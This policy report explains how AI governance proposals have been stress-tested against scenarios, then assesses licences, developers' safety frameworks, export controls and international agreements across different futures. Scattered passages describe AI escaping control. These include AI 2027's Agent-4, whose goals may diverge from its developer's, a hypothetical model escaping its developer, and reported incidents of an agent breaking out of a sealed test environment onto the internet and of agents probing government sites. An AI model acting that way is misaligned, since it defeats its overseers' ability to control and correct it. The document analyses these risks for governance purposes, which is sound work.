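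Some parts of a document can be more out of date than others. GO-Science's introduction gives task lengths of about four minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, which is roughly 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one every three months. Its evidence annex still gives a doubling time of about seven months, from research published in 2025. A department using the annex would plan for much slower change than one using the introduction.

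Some scenarios with specific dates have become more useful with time, because testers can now check their details against events. In the Centre's Plateau, progress has flattened by late 2026 and AI agents still lose their way on long tasks. METR found no flattening, though it was unsure of its evidence. In the Centre's Take-off, AI makes overall progress at the leading companies 1.5 times as fast by mid-2026. Lifland and colleagues calculated a similar figure of 1.7 for Anthropic that autumn, although the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing. The rest of Take-off may not follow, but testers should stop treating its early chapters as remote.

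The factors held up much better than the stories. When GO-Science reviewed its five original uncertainties, it kept them almost unchanged, only moving some details and giving job losses their own heading. It was still unclear who controls AI and whether it does what people intend, but the levels attached to each answer had changed.

Testers can therefore keep using a general type of future for years if they update its starting point. A plateau scenario should be dated and should start from what AI can do on the day of the test, or a year later. Updating the starting point can change the verdict on a proposal even if the proposal stays the same. Suppose a government decides that it needs no emergency cybersecurity programme if AI stalls, because it assumes AI will stall when models can do four hours of a programmer's work. If AI instead stalls after passing 12 hours, criminals who can run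 such models cheaply might automate attacks that officials had assumed would need a skilled team. The programme would then be worth having even though AI had stalled.

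## How have AI governance proposals been stress-tested so far?

A stress test involves writing scenarios and then judging proposals in them. A few teams have published such judgements for AI governance. Between them, they varied the course of AI progress, the assumptions behind a proposal, how much AI does without supervision, and how much time officials have to respond.

### Twenty options in five futures

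The closest match to a test with archetypes is *AI Preparedness*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG). It uses CFG's own five scenarios, from Plateau to Take-off, to choose policies for Europe. Seven team members separately rated more than 40 options from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, then judged how each would do in every scenario and whether it could do harm in any. They also recorded their confidence and voted for ten favourites. The team kept 20 options that did well across the scenarios.

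The published verdicts are words, not scores. The table gives them for five of the options.

| Option | Plateau | Big AI | Arms race | Diplomacy | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified EU capital markets | Valuable, less urgent | Critical | Critical | Important | Essential |
| Public funding for AI safety research | Valuable | Important | Critical | Highly valuable | Essential |
| Technology for verifying AI agreements | Less in demand | Moderate | Essential | Essential | Important |
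| Partnerships with countries such as Japan and Canada | Valuable | Critical | Essential | Important | Moderate |
| Promoting the EU's AI code of practice abroad | Valuable | Critical | Valuable | Critical | A foundation that may need stricter additions |

CFG explains each verdict, so readers can dispute its reasoning. It considers verification technology essential in an arms race because rivals won't trust each other's promises. The technology is less urgent in a plateau, but building it then would leave Europe prepared if events changed.

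Every option in the table helps in every future, partly because CFG kept only options that would be useful in several futures. CFG warns that it may have left out important measures that suit a single future or face prohibitive political opposition. A pause in AI development could be excluded for either reason, so officials can't use the exercise to find out how much a pause would cost Europe if AI progress stalled anyway.

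The team also rated how useful each option would be without comparing it to other uses of the same money, and regret depends on that comparison. A secure public data centre, another of the 20 options, might be useful in all five futures and still be a poor use of money in most of them. If three or more of the seven evaluators saw serious downsides in a particular future, the team flagged the option as potentially controversial but could still recommend it.

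CFG argues that the 20 options work as a system and that adopting only some would undermine it. Yet it acknowledges that its ratings don't capture how the options depend on one another, and it never rated the package as a whole. The urgency ratings are also inconsistent within the document. The summary's six most urgent options include research on making open models harder to misuse and hiring AI experts into government. The conclusion replaces those two with simpler digital rules and a stronger European position in semiconductors.

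None of the five scenarios describes a collapse, and the evaluators all worked for the organisation that wrote the scenarios and helped draw up the options. Even so, they judged the same measures in futures that differ in kind, including one where AI stalls and one where it automates its own improvement.

### One future, followed step by step

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, recommends examining scenarios in depth rather than covering many of them. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone is already doing what best serves their interests, given what the others are doing. If nobody can write such a story, the proposal probably has a serious flaw.

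One of their examples is a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm their systems cause. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company uses an AI called Agent-4 to speed up its research fiftyfold, without knowing whether Agent-4's goals match its own. A Chinese rival is two months behind. The company can carry on and risk losing control of Agent-4, or shut it down and give up its lead. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects that choice, though it might have prevented some risky product releases earlier. The AI Futures Project accepts that someone who mainly worries about criminals misusing AI could reject this story as the wrong test. The two sides would then be arguing about which future to expect, which is more useful than arguing about liability in the abstract.

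The team found a fault in its own plan in the same way. It wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI that was better at programming than any human. But a solid agreement would be much harder to reach without technology for checking compliance, much of which didn't exist. The writers put an emergency programme to develop this technology at an earlier point in the story, and changed which policies they wanted governments to pursue now. This is one of the few recorded cases of a stress test changing an AI proposal.

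The method suits plans meant to solve the whole problem. For a smaller measure, the team suggests adding it to the future the writer already expects and seeing whether the outcome changes. If it doesn't, they suggest finding a story in which the measure does matter and checking how far that story departs from the original. This gives a rough idea of how much the measure depends on unusual circumstances.

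The AI Futures Project names four costs:

- Readers may argue over details, because a story doesn't show which parts the writers feel sure about or which ones the conclusion depends on.
- A story takes longer to read than a list of principles, and policymakers are busy.
- Writers can become more confident while remaining confused about the parts they skipped.
- Writers may become too attached to one path, which the team considers perhaps the biggest risk.

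Even a writer's best guess may be unlikely to come true, so the team recommends writing many scenarios with different starting conditions. It considers a good story necessary but not enough on its own.

One reader objected that the question about equilibrium doesn't suit governments whose leaders act on impulse, and gave American tariffs and export controls as examples. The team replied that people do sometimes act against their interests, but that a writer who relies on this should explain why.

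### The promised plan

The AI Futures Project published its promised policy scenario, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The team recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but does not expect governments to follow it. The scenario does, however, predict what would happen if they did.

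The team published supplements on subjects such as verification, secret AI projects and the plan's assumptions, rather than a single playbook. According to a column by the company TIMEWELL (2026), the team added tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August and a one-page policy summary in September. TIMEWELL also reports that the team put the chance of Plan A happening at 3–15%.

*AI 2040* is useful to testers mainly because it follows an agreement to hold AI back over about eleven years, whereas the endings that the Centre for Future Generations wrote about restraint cover about two. But the writers decided that the plan would succeed, if imperfectly, so the story is better evidence that the plan could work than of how it would fail.

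Critics have begun to describe how such plans could fail. Davidson objects that Plan A lets countries build up huge amounts of computing power while forbidding its use for the most dangerous research, so companies could quickly switch all of it to that research if the agreement broke down. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, discusses this objection and suggests a version that limits computing power itself, which would also be easier to enforce.

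Larsen also says which details matter. In the story, AI companies resume work on stronger models in January 2030, once they are confident they can prevent theft of the models. The plan doesn't depend on that date, but it does depend partly on the parties eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible. Statements like this address one of the four drawbacks by letting critics focus on the assumptions that affect the conclusion.

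Still, a test of one plan can't show that it is better than the others. Larsen writes that nobody has publicly worked through the rival proposals in nearly as much depth. He would like to see scenarios for an indefinite halt, strict domestic regulation without a treaty at first, limits on countries' stocks of AI chips, and a single international project to build advanced AI. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten wanted to know how Plan A would change if AI's self-improvement slowed or stalled. The commenter thought the plan could probably adapt but wanted the authors to describe how.

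### What proposals take for granted

Testers can also examine a proposal without writing a story at all. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, listed the conditions that five American proposals need in order to work:

- OpenAI's 2023 account of how it manages extreme risks
- *Zero Trust AI Governance*, from three civil society groups that want strict oversight of AI companies
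- a 2023 paper in which 24 scholars propose safety standards and licences
- SB-1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024
- a 2024 framework by four US senators, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

For each of five AI governance proposals, researchers looked at which risks it addresses, who would oversee AI, whether the people assigned tasks could carry them out, and whether the measures would achieve the proposal's aims. They then counted how many of the five proposals shared each assumption.

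| Assumption | Proposals that share it |
|---|---|
| Reports from companies about AI development are useful | 5 |
| Safety standards or risk management frameworks are necessary | 5 |
| Government has the experts and capacity for technical tasks | 4 |
| Independent auditors exist and have enough access to AI systems | 4 |
| Developers can turn general guidance into practice | 4 |
| Frameworks for reporting incidents are necessary | 3 |
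| Preventing the theft or leak of models is effective | 3 |

The proposals overlap least in their assumptions about techniques. For example, only two or three assume that watermarks work, or that monitoring the use of computing power does. The others don't necessarily disagree, since they may not cover the subject.

Narayanan and colleagues recommend that policymakes use such lists to find out exactly where people disagree, and that they work on the assumptions many proposals share. For example, all five proposals need government, developers and users to exchange information, so funding ways to do that would help whichever proposal becomes law. This is a sensible way to act early, but it protects against uncertainty about politics, not about the future. If government experts and independent auditors don't exist, four of the five proposals would all be weaker.

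According to the report, incident reporting has no common standard, auditors often lack independence, and the American government may struggle to hire enough technical staff. But the researchers did not judge the proposals' merit, and they left it to others to analyze how sets of assumptions hold up across scenarios. They also did not address when to act, because the proposals rarely discussed the order of their measures. In a discontinuous transformation, that order could matter more than anything else in the proposals.

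### Raising AI's independence until the rules give out

The most systematic test concerns universities. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) uses AI's growing independence as the stress, in three steps. AI first assists a person, then does tasks that the person delegates and reviews, and finally acts on standing authority with little review.

Poudyal applied these steps to five areas of university life, which gave 15 scenarios. In one area, AI helps a student follow a lecture, then attends in the student's place, then represents the student in an appeal. Poudyal collected 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia and fixed the documents, scenarios and scoring rules before judging any of the 75 cases, one for each scenario at each university.

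Poudyal scored each case from 0 to 3 on six points: whether the documents cover the situation, who has authority to decide, whether the rules agree with one another, whether people have a procedure to follow, what safeguards protect them, and how the university would update its rules. A high score on one point cannot make up for a failure on another. A case that scored 3 on five points and 0 on safeguards would average 2.5, but it would still fail if the missing safeguard were critical. This resembles the maximin rule, applied to the parts of a policy instead of to futures.

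A case passed if the documents either settled it or gave a named person clear criteria and a procedure for deciding it, with a chance of review.

| What AI does | Settled by rules | Left to a named person with clear criteria | No complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assists | 2 | 14 | 9 |
| Carries out delegated tasks | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| Acts on its own authority | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The documents usually failed because they named somebody responsible for a decision without giving criteria or a procedure for making it. All 50 cases with a clear failure had this fault, and in 30 of them it was the only clear failure. The other five cases without a complete answer narrowly missed the standard. The results therefore depend heavily on Poudyal's decision that naming a responsible person isn't enough, and a more lenient tester could get a very different total.

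The rules also didn't always fail in order. Two of the five universities failed at the first step on assessed work, but four had settled rules for the second. So at least one could deal with a student who handed an assignment over to AI but not with one who only had AI's help. Testers should record the result for every step, because a list of first failures would miss this.

One person wrote the scenarios, judged the cases and checked the results, so nobody knows how much another judge would agree. The study also covers only public documents, so it may miss good internal procedures at a university, or staff who improvise well when the rules don't cover a situation.

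Poudyal did not try the method on national policy, but it could be useful there. A test of a licence requirement for large training runs might start with a company whose engineers use AI to write the training code. In the second step, the company might have an AI design and carry out the whole run, with staff approving the result. In the third, an AI with its own budget might train a successor whenever it saw a benefit. At each step, the tester would ask who has to apply for the licence, who decides, and how quickly.

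The scoring would have to change, however. Courts can apply an old law to a case its drafters never imagined, and regulators often have broad emergency powers, so a gap in a statute matters less than a gap in a university handbook. Testers would need to include court decisions and general powers in the documents, and at least two people should judge each case separately. Testers would also need to vary something besides AI's independence, because the universities in Poudyal's scenarios always remain open and staffed.

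### Planned responses and tabletop exercises

While these tests examine what a rule or plan would do, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) examines what organisations would do once prevention had failed. Leading AI companies publish policies on what they will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. Mengesha argues that these policies mostly cover one company's decisions and one type of danger at a time. They have no clear trigger, for example, for a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems, or for a model that escapes its developer but can't improve itself.

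Mengesha proposes a public registry to expose such gaps. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would then compare the plans.

In an invented example of what the comparison could reveal, a cloud provider plans to cut off a dangerous customer when the regulator tells it to. The regulator plans to give that instruction after the AI company files a report, and the company plans to report after a two-week investigation. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but together they leave the dangerous system running for at least two weeks.

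Organisations could file impressive plans that they have no ability or intention to carry out. Mengesha suggests bonds that they would lose if they failed to act, and rewards for good plans, such as easier access to government contracts. The panel could also come under the influence of the companies or choose its scenarios too narrowly. If it left out a collapse, the registry would contain no plan for one. The registry itself could also fail in a collapse, because the authority that compares the plans might no longer exist.

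Tabletop exercises, in which people play officials or companies responding to an unfolding crisis, test plans in a similar way, but the participants also react to one another. *Scenario Scrutiny* recommends them because each player follows the incentives of a role, so the resulting story is roughly in equilibrium. RAND ran a series of these exercises about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the report on the series, found that participants' advice to the American government depended on how much time they thought it had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures.

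The participants were therefore judging policies in different futures, although they were playing the same scenario. Organisers could make this a proper test by running the crisis twice, once with three months to respond and once with three years, and recording which recommendations held up both times.

### Computer models and government use

Mengesha also recommends robust decision making (RDM) for AI governance, as an alternative to policies that rest on disputed forecasts, but does not build or run a model. Some of the parts for such a model are available. Larsen reports an estimate that cutting computing power for AI research tenfold would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. An explosion that would have taken one year would then take about six years, or three and a half at the low end of the range.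 If technology for verifying a treaty took five years to develop, it would be ready in time in the first case but not the second. RDM would search for conditions like these among thousands of combinations.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses an economic model to trace the effects of three paths of AI progress up to 2030. Under the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth. Under the extreme one, growth reaches 15% a year and nearly one in five people who do cognitive work is unemployed. The paper aims to compare possible economies rather than policies, though someone could add a tax or a retraining programme and test it on all three paths. All three would still share one model of how the economy works. Neither this paper nor Mengesha's takes a governance proposal through RDM's cycle of finding failures and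 revising, and it is unclear whether anyone has published such an analysis.

It is also hard to know how much testing governments do. Britain's health department has planned with some of GO-Science's scenarios, but a department has little reason to publish where its own policy fails, so a lack of published results is weak evidence that nobody has run the tests. The AI Futures Project sees a similar problem among campaigners. Testing their own favourite policy may produce embarrassing results, and testing a rival's takes a lot of effort for little advantage in the debate.

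Departments that use the British scenarios should also test policies against mixtures of them. GO-Science says the future will include elements of each scenario, so a policy that works in each of the five separately may still fail when, for instance, widely available open models and heavy job losses occur together.

### Which tests use futures that differ in kind?

The table codes three of the tests by the futures they include, using the same criteria as the earlier comparison of scenario sets. The codes are judgements.

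| Test | Continued scaling | Capability plateau | Societal collapse | Discontinuous transformation | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFG's 20 options | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes, for AI |
| Poudyal's university rules | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Only CFG judged the same measures in several structurally different futures. Its method was also the least strict of the three, because it set no fixed standard for failure and did not record which assumption no longer held. Poudyal set a fixed standard but varied only one feature of the world. Narayanan and colleagues did not test against any futures, but they listed the assumptions a tester needs to begin.

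These strengths can be combined. For example, four of the five American proposals assume that independent auditors exist and can examine AI systems. The test for this assumption might be whether an auditor finishes examining a dangerous model before the model can do serious harm. The verdicts that follow are illustrative judgements.

Under continued scaling, the assumption could hold if governments paid to train auditors and made companies cooperate. On a plateau, auditors would have years to study the same few models, but criminals could use old copies that no company was responsible for submitting. After a collapse, the assumption would fail because the audit firms would have closed. In a discontinuous transformation, auditors might still exist, but a newer model might replace the one they were examining before they finished. Under discipline, auditors would also have to look for forbidden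 training runs, which requires different powers from examining permitted models.

A group could do this for every assumption in the Georgetown table in an afternoon or two. It would learn that more money for auditors solves the problem in one future, that a plateau requires a way to deal with models that have no owner, and that a transformation requires the power to stop a model before its audit is complete.

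## Do limits on developing and trading advanced AI hold up in all four futures?

The measures politicians argued about most in late 2026 were licences for developers, companies' own safety rules, export controls, and agreements between states, all of which try to hold advanced AI back. No published test seems to cover all four in structurally different futures, so they have to be judged by reasoning about what each one needs to work.

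The aim in this test is to prevent anyone from building or spreading AI capable of mass harm before it has been checked and safeguards are in place. A measure works in a given future if it still blocks at least one important route to that harm and its drawbacks are proportionate to the benefit. It is redundant if the danger it guards against is gone, and it fails if the danger remains and the measure can be bypassed.

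The table shows judgements about the main conditions each measure depends on. "Yes" means the measure can hardly work without the condition, and "partly" means it works less well without it.

| What the measure needs | Thresholds and licences | Developers' frameworks | Export controls | International agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, visible training runs | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Few developers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
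| Warning time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Working regulators | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chips that come from few suppliers | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| A way to check compliance | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Each future removes different conditions that the limits depend on. If capabilities plateau, latecomers catch up, so advanced AI is no longer confined to a few developers, and much of the harm no longer depends on large training runs. A discontinuous transformation removes warning time. A societal collapse removes regulators, chip supplies and compliance checks all at once.

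### Thresholds and licences

A compute threshold determines who a rule applies to, and a licence is one thing the rule can require. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold but requires no licence. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then look for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The European Commission can change the threshold or apply the rules to a model below it.

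Researchers doubted training-compute thresholds from the start. Sara Hooker warned in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between computation and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Toby Ord pointed out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that companies had begun to get better answers by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, and a training threshold does not count that computation.

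Events have mostly supported both of them. Developers now put a great deal of effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. California's 2025 law on frontier AI (the most advanced models) deals with part of the problem by counting this later training towards its threshold, but it leaves out the computation a model uses when it runs.

A fixed threshold also becomes both too broad and too narrow over time. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* cites estimates that the computation used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, while better methods cut the amount needed for a given result about threefold a year. At those rates, the largest training runs would grow 64- to 125-fold in three years, and a threshold set to catch only the strongest models would catch many ordinary ones. In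 the same period, the computation needed for a model that once took 10²⁵ operations would fall 27-fold to about 3.7 × 10²³, which would put it below the threshold.

Supporters can reply that a threshold is only a first filter, which officials can apply before training starts, when there is no model to test. Narayanan and colleagues note that people often recommend compute limits because governments can adjust them fairly easily. This is a good reply if governments do adjust the limits and the law lets officials also cover a dangerous model that falls below them.

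In the United States, OpenAI publicly supported licensing in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but the federal government later opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have required testing for any developer above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

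| Proposal | Main sponsors | Central power | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release a model | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Binding standards, power to block models, limits on how fast abilities grow | Government evaluators inside the companies |

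All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the act "built to adapt as the technology changes" in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

### What 18 months would cost

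Under continued scaling, the weakest part of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but that most of the other measures would begin only after 18 months. METR's latest estimate is that the length of task AI can do doubles about every 3.6 months. If that trend holds, the delay amounts to

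18 / 3.6 = 5 doublings, and 2⁵ = 32.

Suppose the best AI could do a 27-hour task when the bill became law. By the time the evaluators started work, its successors could do tasks of about 860 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work for one person. These figures apply only to tasks like those METR uses, and the 860-hour figure depends heavily on the trend in task length.

| Assumption | Doublings in 18 months | Rise in task length |
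|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months, the older trend | 2.6 | 6-fold |
| Doubling every 4 months | 4.5 | 23-fold |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 5 | 32-fold |
| 3.6 months at first, each doubling 10% quicker than the last | 6.6 | about 95-fold |
| Capability plateau | 0 | none |

The count also starts only when Congress passes the bill. If that took a year, the total delay would be 30 months, enough for more than eight doublings, or a rise of over 300-fold. If it took three years, roughly the time the EU needed to pass its AI Act, that period alone would allow ten doublings, or a rise of about 1,000-fold.

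A sponsor could answer that rushed standards could be worse than late ones, and that an agency can't test models until it has hired people who know how. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar point about OpenAI's proposed federal framework, which it calls "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites" because the most important requirements, such as risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that do not exist yet.

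That is a reason to start with the measures that are ready. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes how four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, have started to examine its models and safeguards from within the company. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A law could require such arrangements from its first month and set detailed standards later. Otherwise, for 18 months, the Commerce Secretary would have the power to stop a dangerous model but few staff able to identify one.

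### Licences when progress stalls or runs away

If AI progress plateaued, the 18 months would do little harm, and the regulator would have time to learn its job. That job would shrink, though, because much of the harm would come from cheap models that the regulator does not oversee, as with the licence tested earlier. Trahan, Schiff or the SAFE sponsors could fairly say that they wrote their bills for a different problem, and that existing laws against fraud and hacking cover criminals who use old models. But those laws punish criminals after the fact and do not make anyone check a cheap model before a hospital or a bank depends on it. These bills would therefore need the same extra duties for companies that offer AI to the public.

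In a transformation, the rules that matter most are those on models a company has not released, because the most dangerous use of AI might be inside the laboratory, where each AI helps to build the next. The MONITOR Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, requires approval before release, so a company might build several generations of models before it had to apply. The SAFE AI Act also covers internal use. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require meaningful human oversight. Together, these powers would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

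Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposes a similar rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants the law to include "speed limits" that prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, whereas Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days.

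The effect of such a wait is easy to calculate in the simple transformation described earlier, where the first new generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. If every generation must also wait w months, n generations take

T(n) = 12 · (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) + n · w months.

| Wait before each new model may help to build the next | Time for ten generations |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
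| 14 days | about 17 months |
| 60 days | about 32 months |
| 90 days | about 42 months |

A 90-day wait would keep model generations at least 90 days apart, so a regulator that needs two months to examine a model could keep up indefinitely, which it could not do with a 14-day wait. These figures overstate the rule's benefit, because a company could keep using its older models for research during the wait, and a rival outside the law would not wait at all. Even so, this change would do the most to strengthen a licence in a transformation, because it guarantees some warning time.

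### Developers' safety frameworks

Leading companies' published safety policies typically include conditions for halting a model's release and for halting its development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards in place during development. An internal group of leaders recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

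Such frameworks are based on what a model can do rather than how much computation went into it, so Hooker's and Ord's objections don't apply. They need no inspectors, but they need tests that detect an ability before it causes harm and a company willing to act on the results even when that costs money.

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was a real test of limits on AI development. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified its Astra model as the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Later that month, an AI agent in a sealed test environment gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the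 Chinese newspaper 北京商报, reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company decided not to restart the training run involved.

This was OpenAI's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. In August, after an earlier breach, it stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer (Campus Technology, 2026, *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*). In late September it also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

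These events show that a leading developer can stop quickly, but they are weaker evidence that a framework will make it stop. Both pauses followed incidents, and Astra's classification as Critical had not halted training three weeks before the second pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, because most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. The September pause lasted 11 days and did not affect ChatGPT or other public products, so it did the company little harm. OpenAI also set its own condition for resuming, which was that it felt confident it had additional safeguards.

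Rivals did not join the pause. Anthropic told Axios that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for one, although 北京商报 reports that Anthropic suspended non-essential training after incidents of its own. According to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked about coordinating a voluntary pause with competitors, but agreement looked hard to reach. Mengesha points out that Anthropic has proposed letting a developer lower its safeguards if a competitor passes the same danger level without them. Such a clause protects a careful company from losing its lead to a careless one, but it also lets the least careful company set the standard for all.

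Under continued scaling, frameworks work while the companies are few and cautious, and they need outside enforcement. In a joint letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations (2026) argue that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Defenders of self-regulation fairly reply that no official could have responded to the September incident within 18 minutes. The two positions are compatible if companies keep the power to stop and the law decides when they may start again. OpenAI has moved some way towards this. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it doesn't expect such documents to match the rigour of aviation soon.

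A plateau would probably come too late for the frameworks to help. If AI stalled in 2027, the strongest models would already have passed the Critical level for cybersecurity, and within a few years developers with no framework would have equally strong models. The first companies' safeguards would still protect their own customers, but anyone planning to attack a power grid would use a different model. The companies can reasonably say that they never promised to police other developers. For the frameworks to pass this test, governments would have to make their main safeguards mandatory for every provider. Publishers of free models could hardly carry out some of those safeguards, because they cannot monitor copies on other people's computers.

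In a transformation, a company that pauses falls further behind its rivals. In the simple series above, the fifth generation of AI takes about 11 days, the length of OpenAI's September pause, so a rival that kept going would gain a whole generation. Companies would be most tempted to carry on when stopping mattered most. OpenAI says it can now stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, which is fast enough for any future here. A transformation would test whether somebody gives the order. Companies could improve their frameworks by agreeing with one another, and with a regulator, on the signs that would make them all stop.

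### Export controls on chips and models

American export controls target advanced chips. On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites and apps, and exempts technology that is already public.

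The estimates of AI's growth quoted above give a rough idea of what a chip shortage achieves. If better hardware and methods together raise effective computation g-fold a year, a rival with only 1/k of the leader's chips lags by about

ln k / ln g years.

The Centre for Future Generations puts g at 12 to 15, so a tenfold shortage means a delay of 10 to 11 months. If smugglers reduced the shortage to threefold, the delay would fall to about five months. The formula assumes that the rival has equally good methods and that only computation matters, so it indicates only the rough size of the delay.

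Enforcement therefore matters a good deal, but it has been leaky. Hashim and colleagues describe hearings in December 2026 at which members of both houses of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about the diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies can also benefit from American AI without smuggling chips, by training their models on the outputs of American ones or by stealing American methods. Controls on models are more fragile than controls on chips, because a stolen model can be copied any number of times.

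Under continued scaling, export controls can still delay a rival by several months if officials enforce them, and a government could use that time to make its own AI safer. Amodei wants the United States to keep its controls while cooperating with China on safety. Delaying a rival does not reduce the danger from the leader's own models, so the value of the controls depends on how cautiously the leader uses the extra time.

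On a plateau the delay would soon stop mattering, because a rival ten months behind would still reach the same ceiling. Ord's observation would then favour the controls, since the supply of chips would determine how many copies of an AI each country could run. That might matter a lot to an army or an economy, but it has little to do with whether anyone checks dangerous models. Meanwhile the controls would keep reducing sales and giving the rival a reason to build its own chip industry. Supporters could say that the controls should lapse once they stop being useful, and that would be more likely if they expired on a set date unless the government renewed them.

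Faster progress shortens the delay. If effective computation rose a hundredfold in a year, the same tenfold shortage would hold a rival back by only six months. In a transformation, however, AI could advance several generations in six months, so the controls might decide who reached superintelligence first. Whether that helps depends on the leader, because if it races ahead without safeguards, the controls will only have determined who makes the mistake. Export controls would therefore work best in this future alongside a domestic limit on the speed of AI development. They would also have to be in force long beforehand, because cutting off new chips doesn't remove those a rival already has.

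### Agreements to limit or pause development

By late 2026, both leaders of the industry, OpenAI and Anthropic, were asking for limits of some kind. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to slow down but considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so great. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence altogether, but in September Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that no vote was in sight.

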